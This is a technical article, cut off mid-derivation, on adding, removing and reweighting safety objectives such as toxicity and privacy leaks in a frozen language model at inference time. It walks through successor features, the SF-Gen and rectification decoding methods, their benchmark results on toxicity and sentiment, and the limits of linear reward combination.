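# Adding, removing and reweighting safety objectives in a frozen language model at inference time

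## Frozen models, safety objectives and successor features

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. It writes by drawing a token from those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The probabilities come from pretraining, in which developers adjust the model's numerical weights until it predicts a very large body of existing writing well. That writing includes insults, threats and private addresses, and a pretrained model reproduces some of it.

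The common remedy is fine-tuning, further training that makes bad outputs less likely. It takes computing time and has to be repeated whenever the requirements change. The alternative, called inference-time alignment, keeps the pretrained model's weights frozen. A separate component shifts the model's next-token probabilities toward higher values of some reward as it generates text.

Safety requirements change. A bank may want to add a rule against revealing account details, a crime novelist may have good reason to remove a ban on threats, and a hospital may want privacy to count for more than politeness. Ideally, operators could make each change through a setting in the separate component, but most existing methods don't allow this. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, observe that these methods typically optimise a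 single score, so operators either ignore explicit safety constraints or add them as penalties tuned by hand.

Successor features, a technique from reinforcement learning, seem well suited to changing safety objectives in a frozen model. The technique separates a forecast of what a policy tends to do, which takes a lot of training to learn, from a short list of numbers that defines what counts as good or bad. If this separation also holds for text, changing a safety objective only requires changing the list.

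### Text as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning studies how to choose actions to collect reward. Its standard model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions lead from state to state, and a reward. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) describes text generation in these terms. The state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text, with no randomness. The process stops when the action is the special token that ends the text. The finished response then receives a single score as its reward, and every earlier step earns zero.

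A policy is a rule that gives each action a probability in each state, so a language model is a policy. The frozen model is one policy, and the frozen model plus a component that shifts its probabilities is another.

An objective is one thing wanted or to be avoided in the output, such as "no threats", with its own reward or cost (a cost of 1 is a reward of −1). Since the score comes only at the end, a component that steers token by token needs a forecast of it. That forecast is the value of a partial text, which is the total reward expected from there onward under a stated policy. Q is the same quantity for a partial text and a particular next token. Suppose the frozen model, left to itself, finishes a half-written reply with a threat one time in five, and a threat has a cost of 1. The value of the half-written reply is then −0.2. The policy has to be stated because the same words might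 have a value close to zero under a policy that steers away from threats.

### The price of departing from the frozen model

Training a language model only to maximise expected reward damages it. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the best policy under this objective puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or on the few texts that share the top score. A model rewarded only for avoiding offence could therefore answer every question with the same harmless sentence. They also list translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation among the tasks in which researchers have seen fluency and variety drop as reward increased.

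The standard cure is a charge for moving away from the frozen model. Write π₀(y) for the probability that the frozen model gives to a whole text y, and π(y) for the probability under the new policy. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(π ‖ π₀), is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over texts drawn from the new policy. It is zero when the two agree and grows as they part. The aim becomes to maximise

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

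where E[r(y)] is the expected reward under π and β sets the price. A large β keeps the output close to the frozen model. A small one lets the reward dominate.

This problem has an exact solution, which Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls the tilted distribution:

τ(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

τ multiplies each text's probability under the frozen model by a factor that depends on the text's reward, then divides by Z, the sum of these products, so that the probabilities add up to one. Expanding KL(π ‖ τ) from its definition and rearranging gives J(π) = β · [log Z − KL(π ‖ τ)]. Z does not depend on π, and the divergence is never negative and equals zero exactly when π = τ, so J is largest only at π = τ.

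If a frozen model breaks a rule in 10% of its texts and each violation carries a penalty of 1, the tilted distribution breaks the rule in 9.1% of texts at β = 10, 3.9% at β = 1 and 0.2% at β = 0.25. Dymetman shows that as β goes to zero, the tilted distribution tends to the frozen model conditioned on obeying the rule. The probability of violating texts goes to zero, and acceptable texts keep the same probabilities relative to each other. A crude way to sample from that limit is to let the frozen model write, discard any text that breaks the rule and try again.

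*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to control theory work by Todorov and by Kappen in the 2000s and to Ziebart's maximum-entropy reinforcement learning of 2010. According to the paper, researchers working on fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it.

Korbak and colleagues' paper is useful for frozen models because it separates choosing a target distribution from producing text that follows it. Choosing r and β fixes the target. Fine-tuning approximates it by changing the model's weights, while decoding-time methods approximate it by changing how the frozen model's tokens are picked. A system can therefore fail in two unrelated ways, because the target is wrong or because the method approximates it poorly. The target is less certain than the algebra suggests, since rewards usually come from a model of human judgements, and people disagree.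 In two well-known data-collection projects that Korbak and colleagues cite, annotators agreed on 68% and 72% of comparisons.

### Adding, removing and reweighting

If the reward is a weighted sum of several measured properties of the text, the factor exp(r(y)/β) splits into a product with one factor for each property. In theory, for whole texts, we can then remove an objective just by deleting its factor, or add one just by multiplying by a new factor.

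In practice no one can list all texts and multiply, so some trained component has to stand in for the product, and the question is what happens to that component when the list of objectives changes. An objective is modular if an operator can add, remove or reweight it without retraining and without changing how well the output meets the other objectives. This asks something slightly different of each operation:

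- Adding gives weight to something that had none. The new objective has to take effect with the frozen model and the shared parts of the component as they were, and the older objectives have to fare as well as before. A small regression that finds the new weights from labelled texts is compatible with this, because it touches nothing already in place.
- Removing sets a weight to zero. Behaviour should go back to what it would have been had the objective never existed, and the remaining objectives should hold.
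- Reweighting makes one objective count for more or less. Its own violation rate should move in the expected direction while the other rates stay put.

The literature uses the word more loosely. *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) describes alignment modules that an operator can add or remove "with minor retraining of the router", the component that decides which module to apply, so changing the modules still requires some retraining. *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (2025) uses the word for an architecture that lets operators adjust the strength of alignment at inference time without retraining the base model. This reweights safety as a whole, and does little to show whether one safety objective can be removed while the rest stay in place. Neither usage includes the second half of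 the definition, which concerns the other objectives. That half is arguably more important for safety, because an operator who relaxes a rule on profanity does not expect to find more leaked phone numbers.

### Successor features

The idea behind successor features goes back to Dayan (1993), who argued in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* that a learner should treat two states as similar to the extent that similar states follow them. His successor representation describes each state by how often every other state is expected to occur later under a fixed policy. In *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) predicted features instead of states, which made the idea usable when there are too many states to count, as there are with texts.

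Their derivation starts from an assumption about the reward. Let φ (phi) be a vector of measured features of a step, and w a vector of weights, and let the reward at every step be the dot product φ·w: multiply each feature by its weight and add up. Now take the definition of Q for a fixed policy and substitute. With subscripts for successive steps and γ for the discount factor, a number that shrinks rewards further in the future,

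Q(s, a) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + …] = E[φ₁·w + γφ₂·w + …] = E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + …]·w = ψ(s, a)·w.

In the third equality, the weights come out of the expectation because they are the same at every step and are not random. The remaining expectation, ψ (psi), is the vector of successor features, which gives the expected total of each feature from here on if the policy continues. Text needs no discounting, and if φ describes only the finished text, ψ is the average feature vector of the texts the policy would go on to write.

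The vector ψ follows the same kind of recursion as an ordinary value, with the successor features of a step equal to the features of that step plus the discounted average of the successor features at the next one. Any method that learns values can therefore learn ψ, though it must predict several numbers instead of one. Once ψ is learned, computing values for a new w takes only a dot product. Barreto and colleagues call this a modular representation, in which "only the relevant module must be relearned" when either the rewards or the dynamics change. Their examples are an animal for which the value of food and water depends on hunger and thirst, and a factory whose production line is stable while the prices of its goods swing.

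In a simulated four-room building, an agent collected objects of three classes, and the reward for each class changed every 20,000 steps, over 250 tasks. Agents with successor features earned more than double the average return of a method that reuses old policies in a different way, which itself earned roughly double the return of plain Q-learning. At every change of task, the agent with successor features stored its old ψ and began learning a new one. It chose the best action across all the stored policies, a rule known as generalized policy improvement, so the gains did not come from swapping w alone.

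Others have since applied the identity to text. Cao, Fatemi and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Features for Efficient Multi-Subject Controlled Text Generation*, use it for toxicity and related harms and state that an operator can add or remove subjects at runtime. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PAD*, use it for individual users' preferences, such as for concise or expert answers. They write that only the weight vector changes when the preference changes.

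### A worked example

Suppose φ has two features, which indicate whether a finished text is toxic and whether it leaks private data. Each is 1 if the violation occurs and 0 otherwise, and each violation lowers the reward by 1, so w = (−1, −1). The frozen model's next token could be A, B or C, and we have recorded both features for texts it finished after each token.

| Next token | Clean | Only toxic | Only leaking | Both | ψ = (toxic, leaking) |
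|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0% | 0% | 10% | (0.1, 0.1) |
| B | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0% | (0.1, 0.1) |
| C | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0% | (0.3, 0) |

The last column follows from the others by averaging. After A, one text in ten has both faults, so the expected toxicity is 0.1 and the expected leakage is 0.1. B arrives at the same pair by a different route. Multiplying by w gives the scores, and changing w gives new ones without another look at the texts:

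| Weights (toxic, leaking) | Q for A | Q for B | Q for C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1), both count equally | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.3 | A and B tie |
| (0, −1), toxicity removed | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | C |
| (−1, −3), leaks count triple | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.3 | C |

Removing an objective and reweighting one both changed the ranking, and each took a few multiplications. (The switch to C comes at a leak weight of −2, where all three tokens tie at −0.3.)

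Value-guided decoding multiplies the frozen model's probability for each token by exp(Q/β) and rescales, rather than simply taking the top token. If the frozen model gives A, B and C probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and β is 0.1, C drops to about 8% with both objectives in force and rises to about 40% when the toxicity objective is removed. This only approximates the tilted distribution, because Q uses the plain average of the reward over the frozen model's continuations. The tilted distribution depends on the soft value, which is β times the log of the average of exp(reward/β) over those continuations.

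Adding an objective is harder than removing or reweighting one. A new mixture of toxicity and leakage needs only a new w. But the table has no column for dangerous medical advice, so a rule about it requires someone to define the feature, measure it on the frozen model's texts and learn a new component of ψ. *Predictive representations* (2024), a review of this family of methods, describes the general trade-off: storing forecasts reduces later computation, but only certain queries get accurate answers. For example, ψ also can't be used to compute how often a text has any fault at all, which in the table is 10% after A and 20% after B.

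### What has to be true for the promise to hold

The identity Q = ψ·w is exact, but whether it makes safety objectives modular in a frozen language model depends on three premises that the identity does not establish.

The derivation holds for a fixed policy, but the purpose of changing w is to change the policy, so ψ may not be reusable. Lehnert, Tellex and Littman (2017), in *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a ten-by-ten grid in which the goal moved from corner to corner. Their agent with successor features averaged 34.5 steps per episode, against 99.5 for a comparable agent without them, so something useful carried over. But it had to relearn ψ for each goal. When the share of random moves stayed at 30% instead of starting high and decaying, the agent learned the first goal but hit the 200-step limit after the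 goal moved. They attribute this to the fact that ψ predicts future features under one policy, while a new goal requires a different policy.

The same thing happens in the worked example. The pair (0.1, 0.1) for token A describes what the frozen model writes after A without steering. If the component keeps steering after A, faults become rarer and the forecast overestimates them. An operator could accept this error and use the frozen model's ψ throughout, which still accurately describes the frozen model. However, the resulting policy is not, in general, the best one for the new weights.

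The promise also requires every objective of interest to be linear in the features. Barreto and colleagues correctly call their reward model unrestrictive, because any reward can itself be one of the features, but this helps only with objectives that someone thought of before learning ψ. In their second experiment, with a simulated robot arm, the agent trained on four target positions and did well on eight others, but the twelve features were the negated distances to the twelve targets, so each unseen task already had its own feature. Assuming linearity is much riskier for language models. In *Spectral Souping*, Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) explicitly assume that, given expressive enough features from the language model, any reward function is a weighted sum of them. They justify this by arguing that the model's internal features are rich enough to represent the relevant meaning.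 This is plausible for an objective like politeness, but less obviously so for a rule that has exceptions or depends on two properties occurring together.

The remaining premise is that the combination rule must serve each objective as well after the others change as it did before. Chow and colleagues combine separately trained value functions by weighted sums. They note that operators can add or remove these functions, though each addition requires training another specialised policy offline. They also prove a bound on how far the mixture falls short of a policy trained for the exact preferences, but acknowledge that the bound does not shrink to zero even when the stored functions cover every case.

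Weighted sums have a more basic problem, which appears even with the exact tilted distribution and no learning error. With β = 1 and a penalty of 1 on both toxicity and leaks of private data, the tilted distribution leaks private data in 1.5% of the texts that follow token A. Removing the toxicity penalty while leaving the leak penalty unchanged raises that rate to 3.9%. The frozen model leaks here only in texts that are also toxic, so the toxicity penalty had been suppressing leaks too. After token B, where no text has both faults, the same change lowers the leak rate slightly, from 4.2% to 3.9%. Changing one weight can therefore affect the other objective, in a direction that depends on which faults the frozen model commits together. Keeping the leak rate constant would require either a different combination rule or a new leak weight each time the toxicity weight changes.

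## SF-Gen, the first use of successor features in text generation

SF-Gen steers a frozen model away from unwanted text with one auxiliary network, plus a short weight vector for each objective. Cao and colleagues believe it is the first application of successor features to text generation. They tested it on toxicity and sentiment, mostly with GPT-2 large, which OpenAI released in 2019.

Cao and colleagues posted a preprint in November 2023 and never revised it. They presented a later version in July 2024 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. In its abstract, they recast existing methods as reinforcement learning with a value function that estimates how likely a desired attribute is to appear, and they no longer mention rectification, the idea the preprint builds on. Their claims about efficiency and text quality stayed the same, but the preprint's numbers may differ from the conference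 paper's.

### Rectification

The decoding rule comes from an earlier paper by the same four researchers, *Systematic Rectification of Language Models via Dead-end Analysis*, presented in 2023 at ICLR, another machine-learning conference. They argue that methods based on word rules or special prompts ignore how a text may continue. Rectification instead lowers a token's probability more when that token is more likely to lead to a toxic finished text.

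The reward is −1 when the text reaches an undesired ending and 0 at every other step, so Q for a token is minus the probability of an undesired ending after it. Rectification caps the token's probability at 1 + Q. If 80% of the texts that continue from a token reach an undesired ending, Q is −0.8, and the steered model can choose that token at most 20% of the time.

The cap follows from a condition about dead ends. A partial text is a dead end of level b if it leads to a bad ending with probability at least b. If a token leads to such a dead end with probability at least λ, the condition requires the token's probability to be at most 1 − bλ. Such a token leads to a bad ending with probability at least bλ, so its Q is at most −bλ, and 1 + Q is at most 1 − bλ. Capping the token's probability at 1 + Q therefore satisfies the condition for every b and λ, so there is no need to choose values for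 them.

In the theory, Q refers to the policy that best avoids bad endings. SF-Gen instead uses the Q of the policy that wrote the training texts, because it is easier to learn from samples. That policy reaches at least as many bad endings, so its Q is the same or lower. A lower Q makes the cap stricter than necessary, but the condition still holds. Successor features also describe one fixed policy, so SF-Gen can keep using forecasts for the unsteered model and still meet the condition, though with some unnecessary interference.

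However, the rule caps each token's probability separately, so it doesn't limit the overall rate of bad endings. In the earlier example, the frozen model gave tokens A, B and C probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the texts that followed them were toxic 10%, 10% and 30% of the time, respectively. The toxicity caps are 90%, 90% and 70%. Each token's probability is already below its cap, so rectification changes nothing. Multiplying the probabilities by exp(Q/β) with β = 0.1 and renormalizing would cut C's probability to about 3%.

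The cap takes effect when the frozen model gives a high probability to a token that usually leads to an unacceptable ending, such as an obvious swear word. If the model gives that word a probability of 90% and 95% of its continuations are toxic, the cap is 5%. The excess has to go to the other tokens, because rescaling all the probabilities would bring the word back up to 33%. The researchers also used a threshold in their work on rectification, which removes any token whose chance of an acceptable ending falls below it. The threshold also removes risky tokens that the model gives a low probability, but raising it makes the text less natural.

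### A reward that appears only at the end

Rectification alone isn't modular, because each new objective needs its own network to predict Q. Successor features would replace those networks with a single forecast, ψ, and its dot product with a weight vector w. But the standard derivation requires φ·w to equal the reward at every step, and here the reward is zero until the last step.

If a 20-token continuation contains an insult near the beginning, the weights w must give 0 for the first 19 partial texts and −1 for the finished one, although the 19th already contains nearly every word of the finished text. Any features that detect the insult will do so in both. A regression over all the steps also has far more zero targets than nonzero ones. Cao and colleagues conclude that learning w this way is futile.

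SF-Gen solves this by leaving φ·w out of the calculation wherever the reward is known to be zero, so φ·w has to be accurate only for the finished text. A token's successor features are then the expected features of the finished text, instead of a total over every step, and Q is still ψ·w.

In the preprint's derivation, Cao and colleagues remove w from an equation by assuming that the components of w are non-zero, but this assumption doesn't justify the step. For example, the different vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same dot product with w = (−1, −1). The result is still correct, because ψ has to give the right Q for every possible w, and only the expected features do that.

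The change makes the linear reward assumption easier to satisfy, because a weighted sum of features only has to separate good finished texts from bad ones. It is still uncertain whether the assumption holds for unforeseen objectives.

### Training and decoding

SF-Gen needs two trained networks, both built on GPT-2 small. One computes φ for a text by passing GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional hidden state through a linear layer that outputs 64 features. Cao and colleagues trained the features and the weight vectors together, minimising the squared difference between φ·w and the label, summed over all texts and objectives. The sentiment experiments had two objectives and the toxicity experiments had seven.

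Once the features exist, adding an objective only requires a linear regression from the 64 features to that objective's labels. Each regression produces 64 weights, so seven objectives need 448.

The other network predicts ψ. There are two natural ways to train it:

- Let the text finish, compute its features, and use them as the target at every earlier step (the Monte Carlo method).
- Use the network's own forecast one step later as the target, and the actual features only at the end (a method called SARSA).

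Cao and colleagues expected Monte Carlo to do best because appending a token to a text involves no randomness. But choosing the token is still random, so a single continuation gives only a noisy estimate of the average. They found no substantial difference and used SARSA.

The size of the output layer was a bigger obstacle. At each step the network must forecast 64 features for each of the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, or about 3.2 million numbers. A single layer that produces them from 768 inputs would have about 2.5 billion parameters (768 × 50,257 × 64), more than three times as many as GPT-2 large. Cao and colleagues instead used two smaller layers with about 103 million parameters in total. The first compresses the 768 inputs to 32 numbers, and the second expands those to the full output. All 3.2 million forecasts at a given step therefore depend on only 32 numbers, and the paper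 doesn't measure the effect of this limitation.

With both networks trained, SF-Gen chooses each token as follows:

1. The frozen model computes its usual next-token probabilities.
2. The successor-feature network reads the same text and produces 64 expected features for every possible next token.
3. A dot product with an objective's weight vector turns the features into Q. If several objectives are active, SF-Gen keeps the lowest Q for each token.
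4. SF-Gen caps each token's probability at 1 + Q and samples the next token, with the choice limited to the 50 most likely.

Decoding does not use the feature network. To switch off an objective, an operator removes its 64 weights from step 3 and leaves everything else unchanged.

### Results on toxicity

The main experiment used RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of 100,000 sentence openings that people wrote on the web, each with 25 continuations by GPT-2 large. Cao and colleagues randomly chose 10,000 toxic openings for testing. They trained on the rest, using four continuations per opening for the successor-feature network. Perspective API, an automated classifier, provided labels for seven attributes: toxicity, severe toxicity, insult, profanity, identity attack, threat and sexually explicit content.

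At test time, each method generated 25 continuations per opening. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest toxicity score among the 25, averaged over openings, and the other attributes have equivalent measures. Perplexity measures how poorly a larger model, GPT-2 XL, predicts the text, so a higher number suggests less natural writing.

| Method | How it works | Toxicity | Threat | Profanity | Perplexity |
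|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | GPT-2 large alone | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 25.67 |
| PPLM | shifts internal states with a classifier | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 36.63 |
| Self-Debiasing | penalises tokens that a toxic prompt makes likelier | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 34.63 |
| DAPT | further training on filtered text | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 71.90 |
| DExperts | adds a non-toxic model and subtracts a toxic one | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 42.30 |
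| SF-Gen | rectification with successor features | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 48.17 |
| RECT | rectification with one network per attribute | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 52.80 |

SF-Gen roughly halved toxicity and cut threats by about three quarters. RECT did slightly better on every attribute except severe toxicity, where it scored 0.06 against SF-Gen's 0.04. But RECT needed a separately trained network for each of the seven attributes, while SF-Gen needed only one shared successor-feature network and seven weight vectors.

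The claim about fluency is weaker. Cao and colleagues note that SF-Gen's perplexity is slightly better than RECT's, but its toxicity is higher. Toxicity falls and perplexity rises from DExperts to SF-Gen to RECT, which looks like a trade-off with SF-Gen in the middle. All three methods produced text with much higher perplexity than unguided GPT-2 large.

The scores also depend on a classifier that had supplied SF-Gen's training labels, which makes low scores harder to trust. In one of the preprint's examples, the prompt describes a gang shouting threats. GPT-2's continuation, in which the gang promises to kill everyone, gets a threat score of 80%. SF-Gen's continuation gets 1%, although it includes "we're coming for you" and "you're next", which most readers would call threats. A low score may therefore mean that SF-Gen found wording the classifier misses, though a single example can't show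 how often this happens.

Comparisons with other papers are difficult too. Cao and colleagues got lower toxicity scores for existing methods than earlier researchers had. They attributed the difference to an update of Perspective API, so they retested all the baselines. The later paper *PG-CE* (2025) reports a maximum toxicity on toxic prompts of 0.759 for unguided GPT-2 large and 0.492 for DExperts, while the SF-Gen paper reports 0.66 and 0.38. SF-Gen's score of 0.35 can therefore be compared only with the other scores in its own table.

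### Against prompting on a larger model

Cao and colleagues also tried GPT4All-J, an instruction-tuned model with 6 billion parameters. They chose it because it shares GPT-2's vocabulary. With a different vocabulary, the successor-feature network's forecasts would refer to the wrong tokens. They compared SF-Gen with instructing the model to continue the sentence without, for example, rude or disrespectful language.

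Toxicity was 0.69 with no guidance, 0.56 with the instruction and 0.34 with SF-Gen. Insult scores were 0.52, 0.46 and 0.19. These large gaps suggest that a small network can steer a much larger model. The training texts that Cao and colleagues describe came from GPT-2 large, so the forecasts were presumably about a different model from the one they steered.

The result is weaker evidence about prompting in general. Each attribute had only one instruction, with one wording, and models of this size often responded poorly to such instructions. In *UniDetox* (2025), a safety instruction placed before the text had a limited effect on OPT-6.7B, failed to detoxify Falcon-7B and LLaMA2-7B, and made the output less varied. Prompting also depends on how well the model follows instructions, and current models do this far better than a 6-billion-parameter model from 2023.

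### Results on sentiment

The sentiment experiment tested whether SF-Gen could push a text toward a positive or negative tone. For the hardest openings, all 25 of GPT-2 large's continuations had the opposite of the desired tone. For neutral openings, 12 or 13 of the 25 were positive. The table gives the percentage of continuations with the desired tone, according to a sentiment classifier. It also includes GeDi, which reweights tokens with a small model that acts as a classifier.

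| Method | Positive, after negative openings | Positive, after neutral openings | Negative, after positive openings | Negative, after neutral openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 0.0 | 50.0 | 0.9 | 50.0 |
| GeDi | 26.8 | 86.0 | 60.4 | 91.3 |
| DExperts | 31.6 | 94.6 | 64.0 | 96.2 |
| SF-Gen | 46.8 | 82.4 | 70.3 | 83.3 |
| RECT | 52.0 | 92.8 | 74.2 | 91.7 |

SF-Gen beat GeDi and DExperts after hostile openings and lost to both after neutral ones. Cao and colleagues attribute the mixed result against DExperts to how the safety condition is defined. A cap does affect fewer tokens after a neutral opening, where fewer are likely to lead to unsafe text. But RECT uses the same condition and does almost as well as DExperts after neutral openings, so this can't be the whole explanation. SF-Gen's linear value function, which Cao and colleagues blame for the gap with RECT, seems a more likely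 cause.

The training data may also have contributed. Training on every continuation took too long, so for each opening Cao and colleagues kept only the continuations that the classifier labeled positive or negative with the most confidence. Suppose GPT-2 large wrote 20 positive continuations and 5 negative ones after some opening. The network would then be trained on about as many negative texts as positive ones, and would greatly overestimate the probability of a negative ending. So 1 + Q is not an accurate estimate of how often the frozen model's text ends positively in the sentiment experiment. The toxicity experiment avoided this problem by choosing continuations at random.

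Fine-tuning gave better results on a similar test. In *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (2024), a version of GPT-2 large trained with reinforcement learning wrote positive continuations after 59.1% of negative openings and 95.6% of neutral ones. However, the positive tone is built into that model's weights, so changing it would require more training.

### Speed

To measure speed, Cao and colleagues had each method generate 256 words on a single A100 graphics processor and averaged five runs. SF-Gen was faster than Self-Debiasing, DExperts and GeDi. It was slightly slower than RECT with one objective, but became faster than RECT as the number of objectives grew.

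This is expected from the designs. For every token, DExperts runs two extra networks, RECT runs one for each objective, and SF-Gen runs one in total plus a multiplication that takes almost no time. An operator with a single fixed objective gains nothing from successor features, since RECT is slightly faster and usually more effective. SF-Gen makes sense only for operators who have several objectives or change them often.

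### Work since SF-Gen

SF-Gen was tested on an earlier generation of language models, the largest of which had 6 billion parameters. The baselines' settings limited continuations to 20 tokens, and SF-Gen's published examples are about as long, so its network only had to forecast about a sentence ahead. A current assistant may write thousands of tokens in one response, and forecasting the features of the finished text from its first few words is much harder at that length. No independent replication on a current model appears to exist.

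Later papers pursue the same aim by other means. *MAVIS* (2025) starts from the same observation about rewards that arrive only at the end, and uses token-level values to steer the model. Users set the objectives' weights, which are non-negative and add up to one, at inference time without further fine-tuning. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) uses an algorithm to choose the weights that improve whichever objective is doing worst. It tests up to 10 objectives and reports better worst-case rewards than the baselines. *Swiss-Knife* (2026) also allows the list of objectives to change at runtime, but selects outputs by comparing them instead of maximising a score. None of these papers tests SF-Gen's 64 shared features on a model newer than GPT-2.

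## What the separated "dynamics" are in a language model

In robotics, the dynamics are the rules by which actions lead to new states, and an agent may need a lot of experience to learn them. In plain text generation, an action only appends a token, so the only uncertainty is which token the model will choose. Successor features trained on text therefore represent how the frozen model tends to continue a text, rather than how an environment responds to actions.

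This fits the original definition of ψ, which Barreto and colleagues say summarises "the dynamics induced by" a policy in a given environment. ψ therefore always depends on both the environment's rules and the policy's behaviour. For text, only the policy's behaviour has to be learned.

### One policy and one model

If ψ describes habits, it becomes out of date when those habits change. Updating the frozen model changes them, and so does changing the sampling temperature, which controls how even the token probabilities are.

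Steering also changes how the model continues a text, so the frozen model's ψ overestimates the faults in steered text. In the worked example, with a penalty of 1 on each fault and β = 1, the tilted distribution cuts the toxicity rate after token C from 30% to 13.6%.

The new rate holds only for these weights w and this β, so forecasting steered text accurately would require relearning ψ after every change to w. The alternative is to keep the frozen model's ψ and find out what it can still be used for.

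### Tools, users and other agents

Many language models now run commands, search databases and wait for users to reply. The results and replies enter the text, but the model doesn't generate them, so these settings have real external dynamics. A ψ trained on records of such sessions also depends on how the tools and users behaved. It can therefore become wrong while the frozen model stays the same, for example if a search tool begins to return pages with home addresses.

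Other agents are a harder case, because they may change their behaviour whenever their objectives change. In *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?*, Zhao and Li (2026) study teams of agents that each store successor features for several policies. An agent's stored forecasts are based on its teammates following particular policies, which they stop doing when the objectives change and every agent picks new actions from its own library. Zhao and Li prove that the team can then do worse than it would with any single policy in the library, even if each agent's reward depends only on its own actions.

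In another experiment, two agents collected resources on a five-by-five grid for 40 steps. When both aimed for the same cell, they had a set probability of colliding. The table gives the team's total reward on a task where the agents compete for the same region.

| Collision probability | Each agent chooses alone | Team switches policy together | Forecasts take teammates' objectives into account | Retrained for the task |
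|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.77 | 31.52 | 38.44 | 37.56 |
| 0.5 | 21.04 | 31.27 | 30.94 | 31.08 |
| 1 | 7.07 | 31.24 | 31.18 | 30.33 |

Letting each agent choose alone worked best when there were no collisions, but performance collapsed when there were. Switching together was stable because the team always followed a combination of policies it had trained together. Zhao and Li's method, in the fourth column, gives each agent's forecasting network the weight vectors of that agent's teammates as an input and trains a small component to coordinate the agents' choices.

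Outdated forecasts caused only part of the collapse. Each collision subtracted 2 points, and the features didn't include collisions, so ψ would have missed this penalty even with perfect forecasts of everything else. The proof is stronger evidence because it involves no such omitted penalty. Neither result involves language models, but the argument plausibly applies to them too. If two language-model agents share a conversation, changing the safety weights of one changes the text that the other has to answer.

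### What a single stored policy guarantees

The frozen model's ψ does come with a guarantee, which Barreto and colleagues prove for generalized policy improvement, the rule of choosing the best action across all stored policies. If there are n stored policies and the estimate of each one's Q is off by at most ε, the resulting policy π satisfies

Q^π(s, a) ≥ maxᵢ Q^πᵢ(s, a) − 2ε/(1 − γ).

With exact estimates, π is at least as good as every stored policy from every state. It is strictly better if different policies are best in different states.

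The bound is useless for text as it stands, because γ is 1, which makes the error term infinite. But responses have a maximum length, and if at most H tokens remain, the same argument without discounting gives a loss of at most 2Hε. For a 500-token response, an error of 0.001 per estimate could add up to a loss of 1, as much as a whole violation in the worked example.

A frozen model is a single policy, so n = 1 and the theorem reduces to ordinary policy improvement. Always choosing the token with the highest Q gives at least as much expected reward as the frozen model. Value-guided decoding changes the policy less, since it multiplies probabilities by exp(Q/β). With exact estimates it can't lower the expected reward either, because at every step it moves probability toward tokens with higher Q.

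This guarantee covers only the total reward, and it does not bound how far the result is from the best policy. Suppose the frozen model gives A, B and C equal probabilities, and we choose the next token by ψ·w and then let the frozen model finish. With w = (−1, −1), the choice is A or B. The expected total rises from −0.233 to −0.2, as the theorem guarantees, and toxicity falls from 16.7% to 10%, but leaks of private data rise from 6.7% to 10%.

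### The value of the best policy

The quantity ψ·w is the expected reward if the frozen model writes the rest of the text. A component that will keep steering instead needs the soft value, which is the reward that the best policy can achieve from that point on, minus that policy's KL penalty. The soft value follows from the tilted distribution in a few steps.

The tilted distribution multiplies the frozen model's probability for each whole text y by exp(r(y)/β). To find the probability that it chooses token a after a partial text s, add up its probabilities for all the texts that begin with s followed by a, and divide by the sum for all the texts that begin with s. This gives

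τ(a | s) = π₀(a | s) · E[exp(r/β) | s, a] / E[exp(r/β) | s],

where both averages are over the frozen model's continuations. Now define

Q_soft(s, a) = β · log E[exp(r/β) | s, a].

The denominator is the same for every token, so the best policy multiplies the frozen model's probability for each token by exp(Q_soft/β) and rescales. This is the earlier decoding rule with the soft value in place of the plain average.

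Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) state this as a theorem in *Q♯* and credit it to earlier work. It is useful in practice because one can compute the value of the best policy using only continuations from the frozen model. Steering changes the continuations, but the formula already accounts for all later steering.

The soft value still has to be accurate. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Liang and colleagues, 2026) bounds how far the text distribution produced by estimated soft values can be from the ideal one, on a scale from 0 to 1. With rewards between −1 and 1, β = 1 and a typical error of 0.01 at each of 100 steps, the bound is about 0.37. It contains a factor that grows exponentially as β shrinks. At β = 0.1 that factor exceeds 240 million, so the bound no longer rules anything out, though the actual distance may be much smaller.

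The derivation also requires the model to choose everything that enters the text. Suppose β is 0.1 and a database query returns a private record one time in ten, which counts as a violation with a penalty of 1. The formula gives the query a value of about −0.01, as if later steering could pick the harmless result. The correct value is −0.1, because steering the model doesn't control what the database returns. Zhou and colleagues' general equations use a plain average for the randomness of the outside world and an exponential average only for the model's own choices. A safety component for a model with tools would need to make the same distinction.

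### Why the soft value is not linear in the weights

The logarithm of an average of exponentials has a standard expansion:

Q_soft = mean + variance/(2β) + further terms,

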